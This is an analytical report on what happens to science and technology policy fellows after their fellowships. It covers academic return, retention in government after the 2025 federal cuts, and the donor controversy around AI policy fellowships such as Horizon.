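Benjamin Cooper and Richard Werthamer were the American Physical Society's first two congressional fellows, chosen from more than thirty applicants. In January 1975, a few months after their fellowships ended, they warned in *Two physicists on Capitol Hill* that a year out of a 35-year career has "more than a 3% effect". A year is about 3% of 35 years, so they were claiming that, because physics is competitive and moves fast, the harm exceeds the time lost. They advised future fellows not to expect to return to physics without significantly changing their career plans.

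Cooper, who gave up tenure at Iowa State for a Senate committee job, expected tenured physics posts to stay full for at least a generation, which would make the choice hard to reverse. Cooper also thought there were more academic physicists than academic jobs, and that some physicists would have to find work in public affairs. If so, Iowa State could presumably hire someone else, so physics lost little and Cooper took on most of the risk.

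Paul Horwitz, who served with Senator Edward Kennedy in 1975–76, went back to the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, an industrial lab. Scribner and Shoaf quoted him as saying that he "could never accept such a low profile" permanently, but in the original article, *Congressional interactions at very small impact parameter* (1976), he wrote more mildly that the low profile "would be difficult to accept". He described an aide who spends weeks drafting a speech on nuclear proliferation, listens from a back row as the senator delivers it, and gets no mention in the press. Scientists care a great deal about credit for their ideas, and Horwitz was surprised by how much the anonymity bothered him. He also disliked the working conditions, including a 10-by-20-foot room with eight desks and nine telephones.

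Congress probably lost little when someone who didn't want to be a permanent aide left. Physicists may have gained something, because Horwitz's article explained how they could be useful to Congress from outside. He suggested writing to a member of the relevant committee to ask about pending bills, and warned that proposing major changes is useless once a committee has finished with a bill. Supporters of circulation hope fellows will take this kind of knowledge home, though nobody knows how many readers followed his advice.

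Werthamer returned to Bell Laboratories newly convinced that working scientists should take part in national affairs. By August 1977 he had left research for the New York State energy agency.

### What makes return easier

Scientists can return most easily when their employers hold their jobs open. Cooper and Werthamer asked universities to let professors use sabbaticals for the fellowship, and reported "some reluctance" to accept congressional work as legitimate for physicists. Attitudes may differ in fields that study politics. Political Science Now's *Teaching Students about Congress and Civic Engagement* quotes a tenured professor of peace studies who spent a 2009–10 sabbatical as a congressional fellow and compared working in Congress to a chemist's use of a spectrometer. Unlike a new PhD in chemistry, this professor had a permanent job and could treat the year as part of the work.

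Some academics serve in government without giving up their university jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows professors, known as rotators, usually for two years, to help run its grant programs. Physics Today's *Stepping into NSF* points out that physicists with a PhD usually still work in the sector of their first job, and that rotating lets them contribute to government without switching sectors. If the same pattern holds for fellows, people who go straight from a PhD into a fellowship may be less likely to end up in academia than professors on leave. But the pattern may only show that people choose first jobs they like.

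A secure job elsewhere also makes it easier to leave early, so an agency that relies on borrowed professors may lose them quickly when conditions get worse. In April 2025, *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) reported that a travel freeze was threatening to drive rotators away.

The academic job market matters most to people who don't yet have a permanent post. Lâm, Raza and Hansen (2025), in *Engaging Scientists in Science Policy*, describe Canada's science policy fellowship, which placed 20 people with PhDs in government departments in 2022 and closed the following year. They write that there are too few academic jobs for new graduates, so early-career scientists look for other ways to use their training. After the fellowship, Raza stayed in government, and Lâm joined an international research institute that supplies evidence for policy.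 For people like them, the alternative to a policy career may have been another temporary research job rather than a professorship.

"Returned to academia" can describe very different outcomes. In the *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* study of Canadian health researchers, only about half of the alumni in academia were assistant or associate professors. Others were in further postdoctoral training and might still leave academia.

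Fellows also have little time to keep up their research. The American Political Science Association's *Fellowship FAQs* tells applicants to its congressional fellowship that they will work full-time for their host office and should not expect to do much research. Lâm and colleagues suggest reserving part of a fellow's time for a research project. That would make it easier for fellows to return to their fields, but the host office would get less help.

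### What APSA fellows take home

APSA designed its fellowship for people who would go back to their jobs, so it is the best place to look for the benefits of fellows returning to their fields. It began in 1953, two decades before STPF. According to APSA's *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*, the inner workings of Congress were then largely closed to the press and public. APSA expected political scientists and journalists who had worked there to produce better research and reporting, and so to keep the public better informed.

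The program now has more than 2,200 alumni, including professors and reporters but also congressional staffers, lobbyists and a US vice president. APSA doesn't publish how many returned to their old work, but it says its academic alumni use the experience to design courses and simulations of Congress, invite congressional contacts to speak to students, help students find internships, and advise policymakers.

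The most detailed account comes from Bruce Oppenheimer, a political scientist who worked as a fellow in 1974–75 for Representative Gillis Long, a member of the House Rules Committee. In *Reflections on 65 Years of the APSA Congressional Fellowship Program*, Oppenheimer (2018) traces his research on the Rules Committee, the filibuster, energy policy and the 1976 race for House majority leader to his fellowship. He also met another fellow, Larry Dodd, with whom he edited *Congress Reconsidered*, a collection first published in 1977 and in its eleventh edition by 2018.

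Some of the benefits came from contacts. Oppenheimer was once interviewing Representative Lud Ashley, who was in a hurry and gave terse answers. Representative Joe Moakley walked past, greeted Oppenheimer by name, and told Ashley that Oppenheimer had done good work on the Rules Committee. Ashley immediately became more forthcoming. A researcher without that history would probably have gotten a worse interview, although Oppenheimer admits that such help may also influence what the interviewee says.

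Oppenheimer describes the fellowship's benefits as modest at first and large over a career. If this is typical, a survey taken a year or two after the fellowship will miss most of the benefit. But he also regrets that, over his career, fewer published studies of legislatures have drawn on interviews and first-hand observation, which the fellowship teaches. The fellowship may have slowed this decline but evidently didn't prevent it.

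APSA's experience is also an unusually favorable case, because political scientists can study Congress while working there, whereas a physicist who spends the year on energy bills returns with no new physics research.

### STPF alumni and California's fellows

The University of Utah's *U professors impact federal policy through D.C. fellowships* profiles two STPF alumni who returned to universities and use the experience in different ways. Paul Rubin worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren on a 2017 fellowship from an education research society that partners with AAAS. Rubin now studies how governments make education policy and how well organizations supply policymakers with information. Ryan Stolley, an organic chemist, spent about two years at the Department of Energy managing projects on non-technical barriers to solar power, such as financing. Stolley now helps run a university research program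 for students and works for a startup, and finds the fellowship useful for managing programs and winning grants.

Only Rubin's work clearly contributes to policy, and a scholar of education policy might have done similar research without the fellowship. Stolley's account is better evidence that the year taught him new skills, but the skills he mentions mainly help his university and the startup.

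AAAS (2024) told alumni in a newsletter that returning to academia is "not uncommon" and need not end their influence on policy. The newsletter describes academics who took different paths after their fellowships. ConSandra McNeil, an NSF fellow in 2018–20, has since had three promotions in higher education and become interim vice president for research and economic development at Jackson State University. Gail Webster, a former professor at a liberal arts college, later worked on science education for the Defense Department and credits the fellowship with expanding her goals beyond the campus. AAAS doesn't report how common either path is, and its figure for alumni who advocate for policies combines those who returned with those who stayed in government.

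A fellowship can change a career without advancing it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Decades of Impact*, about a fellowship for health professionals, quotes Philip Marion, a 1994–95 fellow who didn't think the fellowship had helped his career but was certain it had changed it.

Fellows appear to return to their fields much less often in California's state fellowship, which has placed 172 scientists with PhDs since 2009. By the program's own count, about 84% of its alumni had policy-related careers in 2024, with 36% in state government and 48% in related jobs in Sacramento. That leaves about 16%, or fewer than 30 people, for everything else, including research.

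The program's selection rules may partly explain the low rate of return. At first the California Council on Science and Technology, which runs the program, chose fellows mainly for their academic achievements, but some struggled with the pace and politics of the legislature. The council now ranks scientific and technical ability last of five criteria, after leadership potential, communication and collaboration, commitment to the mission, and ability to benefit from the fellowship. People who do well on the first four may be less attached to research than the early fellows were. So the low rate doesn't show that a year in Sacramento makes scientists give up research.

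### Whether returners do more than their peers

The closest controlled evidence comes from NSF's rotators. They organize the review of grant proposals and often help decide which to fund, so they learn what kinds of proposals the agency funds. In *The value of insiders as mentors* (2020), Hoenen and Kolympiris examined whether newly hired assistant professors raised more research money when a colleague had just returned from NSF.

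New professors may choose departments with successful colleagues, and strong departments may attract better candidates. To deal with this, Hoenen and Kolympiris used three comparison groups:

- people who joined the same department at different times, before or after the rotator's return;
- people who had the same PhD adviser and graduated at about the same time, but joined departments without a rotator;
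- people who joined the same university at about the same time, but in comparable departments without a rotator.

New professors with a returned rotator in their department raised about $200,000 more than those without one, nearly half an average first NSF grant. They were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants, but not large ones. The effect appeared within two years of the rotator's return and then declined, presumably because knowledge of the agency's priorities goes out of date.

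This is good evidence that academics bring useful knowledge back from government and share it. But the benefit to science as a whole could be much smaller than $200,000 per professor. NSF funds about 12,000 of the 40,000 proposals it receives each year, so a grant won with a rotator's advice might otherwise have gone to someone else. The study also doesn't show whether rotators or their colleagues did more to inform policy.

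*Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (Tomokiyo, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring policy influence. It compares 101 researchers who worked on the World Health Organization's 2021 air quality guideline with 101 others who studied similar topics and had similar publication and citation records in 2015. Intergovernmental organizations' documents cited the guideline group significantly more than the comparison group from 2020, and academic papers did from 2022.

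Selection could explain part of the gap, because the WHO may have picked people whose influence was already about to grow. The guideline may also have directly widened the gap, since members of the group wrote 101 of the 183 academic papers it cites. Contributing to a guideline doesn't require leaving a research job for a year, so the study can't show whether the benefits of a fellowship outweigh the drawbacks of the time away.

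A study of returned fellows could use a similar method, with STPF finalists as the comparison group. But comparing only the fellows and finalists who now work in research would be misleading. Suppose there are 100 fellows and 100 finalists, and half of each group is very interested in policy. Suppose also that the fellowship leads more of the interested people to stay in government, but doesn't affect what anyone does after returning to research. In both groups, 60% of the interested researchers advise officials, compared with 20% of other researchers.

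| Now in research | Fellows | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Very interested in policy | 10 | 30 |
| Less interested | 50 | 50 |
| Advise officials | 16 of 60 (27%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |

The fellowship has moved more of the researchers interested in advising officials into government, which gives the false impression that it makes researchers less likely to advise them.

Researchers could reduce this problem by studying professors who already had permanent jobs when they applied. If nearly all the fellows return to those jobs and nearly all the unsuccessful finalists stay in theirs, both groups will still include most of the people who are most interested in policy. Researchers should also record how much policy work each person did before applying, since some finalists will already have advised officials.

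The study would need about 140 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 35% in the share who advise officials. If 20 professors in each STPF class qualified, reaching that number would take seven classes. The researchers should measure outcomes after two, five and ten years, because the rotators' effect faded quickly while Oppenheimer's benefits took decades to build up.

When comparing fellows with finalists, AI governance programs should use public records where possible, such as testimony, advisory committee membership and citations in policy documents, because surveys may reach far fewer finalists than fellows. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* covers 355 alumni and 569 interviewed applicants. If the National Cancer Institute program's survey went to all of them, 53% of the alumni responded but only 9% of the applicants did.

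The study should count research papers as well as policy work. If professors who became fellows published about 3% less over their careers than the finalists, the fellowship year alone would roughly account for the gap. A larger gap would support Cooper and Werthamer's warning.

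## How hiring rules and federal cuts affect who can stay

Whether fellows stay in government depends heavily on whether it is hiring. In 2025 the US government froze hiring, fired many recent recruits and dismantled USAID, so people lost jobs that an earlier survey would have counted as successes. A year later, a federal program for technologists reported that 87% of its graduating fellows were staying in government.

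Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows want to stay, that offices want to keep 60 of the 80, and that half of those offices can hire. The conversion rate is 30%. If a hiring freeze leaves only one in ten of the offices able to hire, the rate falls to 6%, even though just as many fellows want to stay and offices want to keep just as many of them. Moore estimates that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress and just under a third can, which implies that about half of those who want a job there get one.

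### Three routes to a permanent job

The obstacles depend on who employs the fellow and who pays.

| Route | Who pays during the fellowship | What the fellow needs in order to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appointment, as in PMF | The agency | To complete a two-year probation and convert |
| Congressional placement, as in TechCongress | An outside sponsor | An office with room in its own budget |
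| Contractor, as in STPF at USAID | The agency, through the contractor | A separate federal job |

PMF's route was the most direct, since its fellows already held agency jobs with full pay and benefits (Bogardus, 2025, *Trump terminates presidential fellows program*). But their probation lasted the whole two years, compared with about one year for most new federal employees, and agencies can fire people on probation more easily.

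In Congress, the main obstacle is money. APS has offered its congressional fellows a stipend of $88,992, plus an allowance for relocation, professional travel and medical insurance premiums. To keep a fellow, an office has to replace all of that from its own budget, even though it may be able to get a new fellow for free.

All Native Managed Services legally employed the fellows at USAID, so an office that wanted to keep a fellow had to hire them into a different job. One fellow wrote that the placement had "turned into a more permanent position with my office".

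USAID also offered fellowships at its overseas missions that came with a limited appointment in the Foreign Service. Only current fellows and alumni who had served in the previous six years could apply. Someone who took this route became a federal employee but still didn't have a permanent job, so a survey could reasonably count them either way.

Working for a contractor also exposed fellows to changes unrelated to their offices. In their 2020–21 reports, several complained about an upcoming switch to a new employer. One expected to lose employer contributions to a retirement account, and another had to give up a semester of a part-time course. Problems like these could push a fellow to leave an office that wanted to keep them.

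### Clearances and deadlines

Every USAID fellow in 2020–21 had to start an investigation for either a Secret clearance or a lower approval called public trust. Some fellows were still waiting for a Secret clearance as the contract neared its end in January 2022, nearly five months into the fellowship year. All of them had one by the time they moved to the new employer.

A long wait for a clearance is a serious problem in a one-year fellowship, because the fellow may be unable to do some of the work that would persuade an office to hire them. Once granted, a clearance probably helps the fellow get hired. The contractor passed the fellows' clearances on to their next employer, and an office that needs someone quickly has good reason to prefer a person the government has already investigated.

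STPF fellowships also end on a fixed date, August 31, and federal hiring takes 98 days on average. A fellow who wants to start a federal job on September 1 would need the hiring process to begin by about May 26. A fellow who hears about a vacancy in July will probably face a gap without pay, unless they have a second fellowship year.

At USAID, fellows and offices had to say by mid-March whether they wanted to renew. A second year gave fellows 12 more months to find a job and the freedom to leave when they found one, which helps explain why many second-year fellows left early. APS's congressional fellowship lasts only one year, so some of the difference in retention between agencies and Congress could come from the length of the placement.

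### The end of PMF

On February 19, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (White House, 2025), which directed OPM to withdraw PMF's regulations and promptly close the program. The order also abolished the federal executive boards, which, according to Government Executive (2025), helped agencies outside Washington coordinate. Because the order was a broad attempt to shrink the bureaucracy, the closure is weak evidence about how well PMF had worked.

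The Office of Personnel Management canceled the application for the class of 2025 the same day, according to its *Termination of the PMF Program* (2025). A separate order to lay off nearly all probationary employees affected current fellows. By March, agencies had fired hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

The Internal Revenue Service fired McKenzie Hartman, an economist in its research division, in a letter that cited her performance, although her colleagues had praised her work. Bianca Nelson had never planned to leave the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and her boss did not know she had been fired until she forwarded the email. A survey that recorded only where they worked in April 2025 would not distinguish them from a fellow who left government after disliking the work.

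The two-year probation made PMF fellows more vulnerable than other recruits. If an agency hires ten fellows and ten other people each year, and the others have a one-year probation, about 20 fellows and ten other recruits are on probation at any time. A court later ruled the firings illegal but didn't order agencies to take back many of the people they had fired.

These firings could also distort future studies. The best causal study compared fellows with finalists, many of whom had found work outside government. The 2025 federal firings put fellows at risk, but not finalists from the same class who worked at a consulting firm. A study of the 2023 and 2024 classes could therefore find a much smaller effect than earlier studies did, or even a negative one, though the program had selected and placed people in the same way.

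### The closure of USAID

In early February 2025, the administration planned to cut USAID's workforce from roughly 10,000 (WBUR, 2025) to fewer than 300 (Fortune, 2025). The administration also canceled the Payne fellowship, which supported graduate students preparing for careers at the agency, leaving 60 fellows without their financial aid.

The closure probably displaced few serving STPF fellows, because USAID had already replaced STPF with its own program, the Science for Development Fellowship. USAID's *Science & Technology Fellowships* (2024) lists four fellowships, and STPF isn't among them. The new fellowship lasted two years, with an optional third. It paid at grade 12 or 13 of the main federal pay scale, according to George Washington University's *USAID Science for Development Fellowships*, so fellows could have moved to a permanent job at the same grade without a pay cut.

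The first class had 19 fellows. One of them, Charla Burnett, worked on energy and hoped to join the permanent staff. In Defector's *An Interview With A Fired Science For Development Fellow At USAID*, Burnett said the fellows were among the first at the agency to lose their contracts and had two hours to clear their desks. Two of the 19 were about to start full-time jobs and lost those too.

Former STPF fellows whom USAID had hired were also at risk. For example, the Materials Research Society's 2015 list includes 26 former fellows, 13 of them in federal posts, and four of those 13 were at USAID. If those four had still been there in 2025 and had left government when the agency closed, the share in federal posts would have fallen from 50% to 35%, assuming nobody else had moved.

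### Fewer vacancies at science agencies

Most agencies that host fellows survived but shrank. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used OPM data to calculate how much staff numbers had fallen since Trump took office in January 2025.

| Agency | Fall in staff |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Over 30% |
| NASA | 24% |
| National Institutes of Health | About 20% |
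| US Geological Survey | About 20% |
| NOAA | About 20% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 17% |
| Department of Energy | 15% |
| All federal civilian staff | About 10% |

AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists all of these agencies except NOAA as hosts for 2026–27. NOAA matters more to the Knauss fellowship, since 31% of former Knauss fellows worked there in 2017. If those fellows left at the same rate as the agency shrank, that share would drop to about 25%.

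For someone finishing a fellowship, the lack of hiring is probably a bigger problem than the departures. New employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce at these agencies in 2025. The hiring freeze began in January 2025 and had no end date as of February 2026.

Government Executive's *Nearly 95k science employees left government as Trump downsized agency workforces* (2026) reports that Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science agencies for fiscal 2026. More money wouldn't necessarily have created vacancies, because an agency under a hiring freeze may have the money but not the permission to hire. A congressional office that wants to keep a fellow, by contrast, usually lacks the money.

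The headline of that article refers to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that works to improve government, which found that the science workforce shrank by 11.9% between September 2024 and December 2025. The measure is broad, since a loss of 95,000 people at that rate implies a starting workforce of about 800,000, and the agencies include the National Park Service. Many of those who left therefore weren't scientists.

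The number of PhD holders who left is a better guide to what happened to people like STPF fellows. The journal Science reported that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government in 2025. According to The Daily Beast, they were 3% of everyone who left but 14% of the government's employees with such doctorates. Comparing that 14% with the 10% fall in the whole workforce doesn't show that PhD holders left at a higher rate than other staff, because only the 10% figure is net of new hires.

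OPM classified most of these departures as voluntary. But the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* argues that many people probably left because the administration's actions made them fear being fired. Around 5,000 of the more than 15,000 people who left the agencies in Zhang's analysis had accepted an offer to resign and keep their salaries for several months. An alumni survey that recorded only whether someone had resigned would miss this pressure.

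The offer also makes the timing of a count important. NASA's losses since January 2025 rose from 12% to 24% when OPM added one month of data, and 95% of the additional departures came through deferred resignation. A December 2025 survey of former fellows at NASA would have counted people who had already agreed to leave as employed there.

### How far the AAAS class fell

AAAS's figures of 281 fellows for 2024–25 and 148 for 2025–26 may not cover the same groups of fellows. The 2024–25 figure almost certainly includes second-year fellows. AAAS's *STPF ushers in 50th anniversary with its largest fellowship class* (2022) gives a figure of 300 for 2022–23, then a record, which must also include them.

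The figure of 148 is harder to interpret because it could count only new fellows or all fellows. It comes from a template for announcing awards, which describes the fellows as "selected" and "chosen", and this suggests new fellows only. But the template also refers to the "53rd class", and a similar university announcement in 2021 gave 284 for that year, too many to be new fellows alone. If AAAS still counts the same way, the class did fall by almost half.

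The number of executive-branch fellows appears to have fallen. With about 38 fellows in Congress, a usual intake would leave roughly 110 to 160 for the executive branch, but the 2025–26 class had 102 executive-branch fellows. The drop could be as small as eight if the 148 counts only new fellows, and much larger if it doesn't. AAAS warns that the class size changes in the first few months as fellows wait for security clearances.

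AAAS doesn't appear to have published a total for its 2026–27 class. It still lists placements at agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, as well as in Congress. NSF is also listed, despite losing nearly a third of its staff. Agencies that can't hire may find fellows especially useful, so the class could be large even if very few permanent jobs are available.

AAAS has also begun to place scientists outside the federal government. In its May–June 2025 newsletter, AAAS told alumni that it was looking for private organizations to join a pilot. The pilot became the Pathways to Policy Fellowship, which had six members in 2025–26. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) shows that AAAS offered the fellowship again for 2026–27, alongside a congressional cohort for AI. The timing suggests a response to the cuts, although AAAS presented the pilot as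 building on STPF's success. If the new fellowship grows, the share of fellows who stay in policy could hold steady while the share in government falls.

### Where hiring continued

The US Digital Corps, which places early-career technologists in federal agencies, graduated its largest class in the summer of 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reports that 71 fellows from 21 agencies finished and that 87% of them were continuing in full-time government jobs. This is well above any retention rate AAAS or TechCongress has published.

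The 87% covers only people who graduated. Kuang, who directs the program, doesn't give the number who started. If 85 had started and 14 had left or lost their jobs before graduating, the 62 would be 73% of the original group. The figure also describes the first weeks after graduation, and "full-time" doesn't necessarily mean permanent.

Even so, the result shows that retention could be high during deep cuts. The Digital Corps is part of the General Services Administration, a federal agency whose acting technology director called such programs critical to the administration's technology priorities. STPF recruits from every field of science, including some that the administration was cutting. An ecologist and a software engineer who did equally good work as fellows could have very different chances of getting a federal job afterward.

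Congress also continued to take fellows. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports that all 15 fellows in its 2026 class found places with members or committees. But outside money pays for these placements, so they don't show that more offices can afford to keep a fellow.

### Where displaced fellows went

Nobody appears to have published a count of where displaced fellows and alumni went. In AAAS (2025), the March–April alumni newsletter, Alexander said that the changes were affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni, but gave no numbers. AAAS set up two new alumni groups, one on how public service can adapt and one on international aid and global security. Twenty-nine people, less than 1% of alumni, had expressed interest, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many had lost jobs.

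The individual accounts come mostly from the first weeks after the cuts, when few people had found new work. The PMF fellows in the Associated Press report were applying for jobs, studying for accounting exams or volunteering, and several hoped to return to government. Burnett had applied for more than 60 jobs. She had a job lined up for the week after she was fired, but it was with a federal subcontractor, and the government cut the funding.

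Burnett's experience suggests that policy work outside government is less secure than retention figures imply. Federal spending on research and development contracts fell 23% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and science agencies' spending on project grants fell 24%. Many of the nonprofits, universities and contractors that might hire a former fellow depend on that money, so they can be short of funds just when the government stops hiring.

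Fellows with a job to return to had more protection. Julia Diaz, for example, was finishing a second year at the Department of Energy before going back to a faculty position at the University of California San Diego, according to the same AAAS newsletter. Some of Burnett's colleagues had come straight from their PhDs and, she said, couldn't claim unemployment benefits because they had no earlier work history.

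Researchers could separate the program's effect from the job market's by comparing former fellows with other employees who joined the same agency in the same year, at the same grade and in the same occupation. If both groups left at the same rate in 2025, the cuts would be the likely explanation, but if fellows stayed more often, their training or contacts may have helped. OPM publishes much of the workforce data, but AAAS would have to identify its alumni, and OPM has redacted some lengths of service. At the Department of Energy, for instance, the data show 12 physical scientists with less than a year of service in 2025, down from 116 in 2024, but omit the length of service of more than 200 others.

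## What AI policy fellowships report, and the dispute over their funding

The Horizon Fellowship reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, a higher rate than AAAS or TechCongress has published. The figure includes jobs at think tanks as well as in government, and it probably describes fewer than 90 people. Layoffs like those of 2025 would barely affect it, because a fellow who loses a federal job and joins a think tank still counts. Critics accuse Horizon's main donors of using the program to put people who share the donors' worries about AI into the offices that write AI policy.

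### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Applicants for the 2027 class don't need a doctorate or policy experience, according to its notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and take a short paid work test.

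| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. Other fellows apply to a think tank, congressional or executive-branch track. Fellows train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Nearly all of them find a host. Horizon pays their salaries, and they can renew for up to two years in total.

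Fellows can also move between sectors. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* that a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the reverse. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* describes a fellow who was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, before moving to the executive branch. A count of placements by sector could classify O'Neil under either one.

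Zwetsloot has said he hopes for a day when programs like Horizon "are no longer necessary" because government offices have their own experts. The Hewlett Foundation has the same goal for TechCongress. Given that goal, the natural measure of Horizon's success is the number of its alumni in government.

### What the 90% covers

The 2027 notice lists the State Department, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as places where alumni have worked. It doesn't give the number of alumni, and it doesn't separate government jobs from think-tank jobs.

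The 90% figure Horizon was advertising in July 2026 can't cover many more than 85 people, so no more than about eight of them can have gone into other work. In August 2025, Horizon's notice *2026 Horizon Fellowship* counted more than 85 fellows and alumni together. The next class hadn't finished by July 2026, and some of the earlier fellows were probably still serving.

The share of Horizon alumni in government could be much lower than the 90% in policy jobs. If 55 of 60 alumni took policy jobs but 25 of those jobs were at think tanks, only 50% went into government, close to the share the Knauss fellowship reports. Horizon must already have the information to settle this, since it needed to know where alumni went in order to calculate the 90%.

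An earlier assessment by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, gave an even higher figure. *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that every fellow who had finished had stayed in "policy and public service roles". The assessment is undated, but it describes Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it was probably written before he left office in January 2025. By then only the first two classes would have had time to finish. They had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

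The 100% figure therefore covers at most about 35 people. With 35 out of 35, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 90% to 100%, so the later figure of "over 90%" doesn't show a decline. Both figures exclude anyone who quit before finishing, unless Horizon counts them as alumni.

Founders Pledge was more cautious about cause and effect. The several current and former fellows it interviewed all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge concluded that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers. It still called Horizon one of the best bets for donors in the field. Fellows are likely to speak well of a program that has just given them a salary and a new career, and Founders Pledge doesn't describe interviewing any rejected applicants.

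Some of the think-tank jobs may also depend on the same donors as the fellowship. Horizon has placed fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at RAND, a large research institute. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for Horizon's first class, gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. If CSET hires a former fellow, the donor may have paid for both the training and the job. The fellow has still entered policy work, but the hire is weaker evidence of demand from other employers than a job on a Senate committee's payroll.

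At least some fellows have made that second kind of move. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its first Horizon AI fellow full-time. Two other fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, received offers to stay in government.

### AI fellows from AAAS and TechCongress

AAAS's AI Rapid Response Cohort began with a dinner in July 2023. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, told the head of AAAS that Congress couldn't wait until the next regular class in September 2024 for help with AI. Within about two months AAAS had recruited six fellows. Five had doctorates, and two had worked at large technology companies. They went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly, as Bordelon reported.

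Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. The corporate funding was unusual for AAAS, whose main program relies mostly on the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. Mundie helped raise the money and said the idea was entirely his own, which OpenAI confirmed.

The cohort again had six members in Congress in 2025–26, working on subjects such as privacy, intellectual property and employment. AAAS named the Moore Foundation and partner scientific societies among its sponsors when it announced that class. It mentioned no technology company, but the list isn't complete, so the companies may still be contributing.

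AAAS doesn't appear to have published where members of the cohort went afterward. If the cohort has taken six people every year since 2023, only 18 had started by 2025–26, too few for a reliable retention rate. Horizon has its own "AI Rapid Response Fellowship", which sends experienced professionals to the executive branch, so anyone publishing figures in the future will need to specify which program they describe.

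TechCongress has no separate AI track, and Moore considers it a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Its fellows still work on AI when their offices need it. In late 2023, fellows were working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune. TechCongress's conversion counts combine these fellows with the other fellows, so they can't show whether AI specialists are more likely to stay.

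### The case against Horizon's donors

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could destroy humanity. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

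By then, Horizon fellows worked for all three senators leading on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a license before developing advanced AI.

Critics raised two objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would draw attention away from existing problems such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had links to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on the board of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

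The first objection has better evidence. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document stated that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity and stated that candidates weren't expected to hold any particular worldview. It shows that the founders had their donor's priorities in mind when they described whom they wanted, but doesn't prove that the program rejected people who disagreed. Horizon later removed the language about catastrophic risks from its web page.

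The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes a similar case about limiting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. The Senate later added it to its version of the annual defense bill.

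This sequence of events doesn't show that the fellow influenced the bill. Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it. National security hawks also favor such controls, so a Republican senator might well have introduced the bill without a fellow. The example also fits poorly with the idea that Horizon serves AI companies in general, since the letters criticized one of the industry's most important suppliers.

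Horizon's early dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna is clearer. Good Ventures, another of their foundations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. At the pay and benefits Horizon now offers, 20 standard fellows cost about $3 million a year, so the donation could have paid for the whole second class nearly four times over. The donation was about twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025, but less than half what Meta spent, according to figures in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026).

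### How Horizon and the host offices answered

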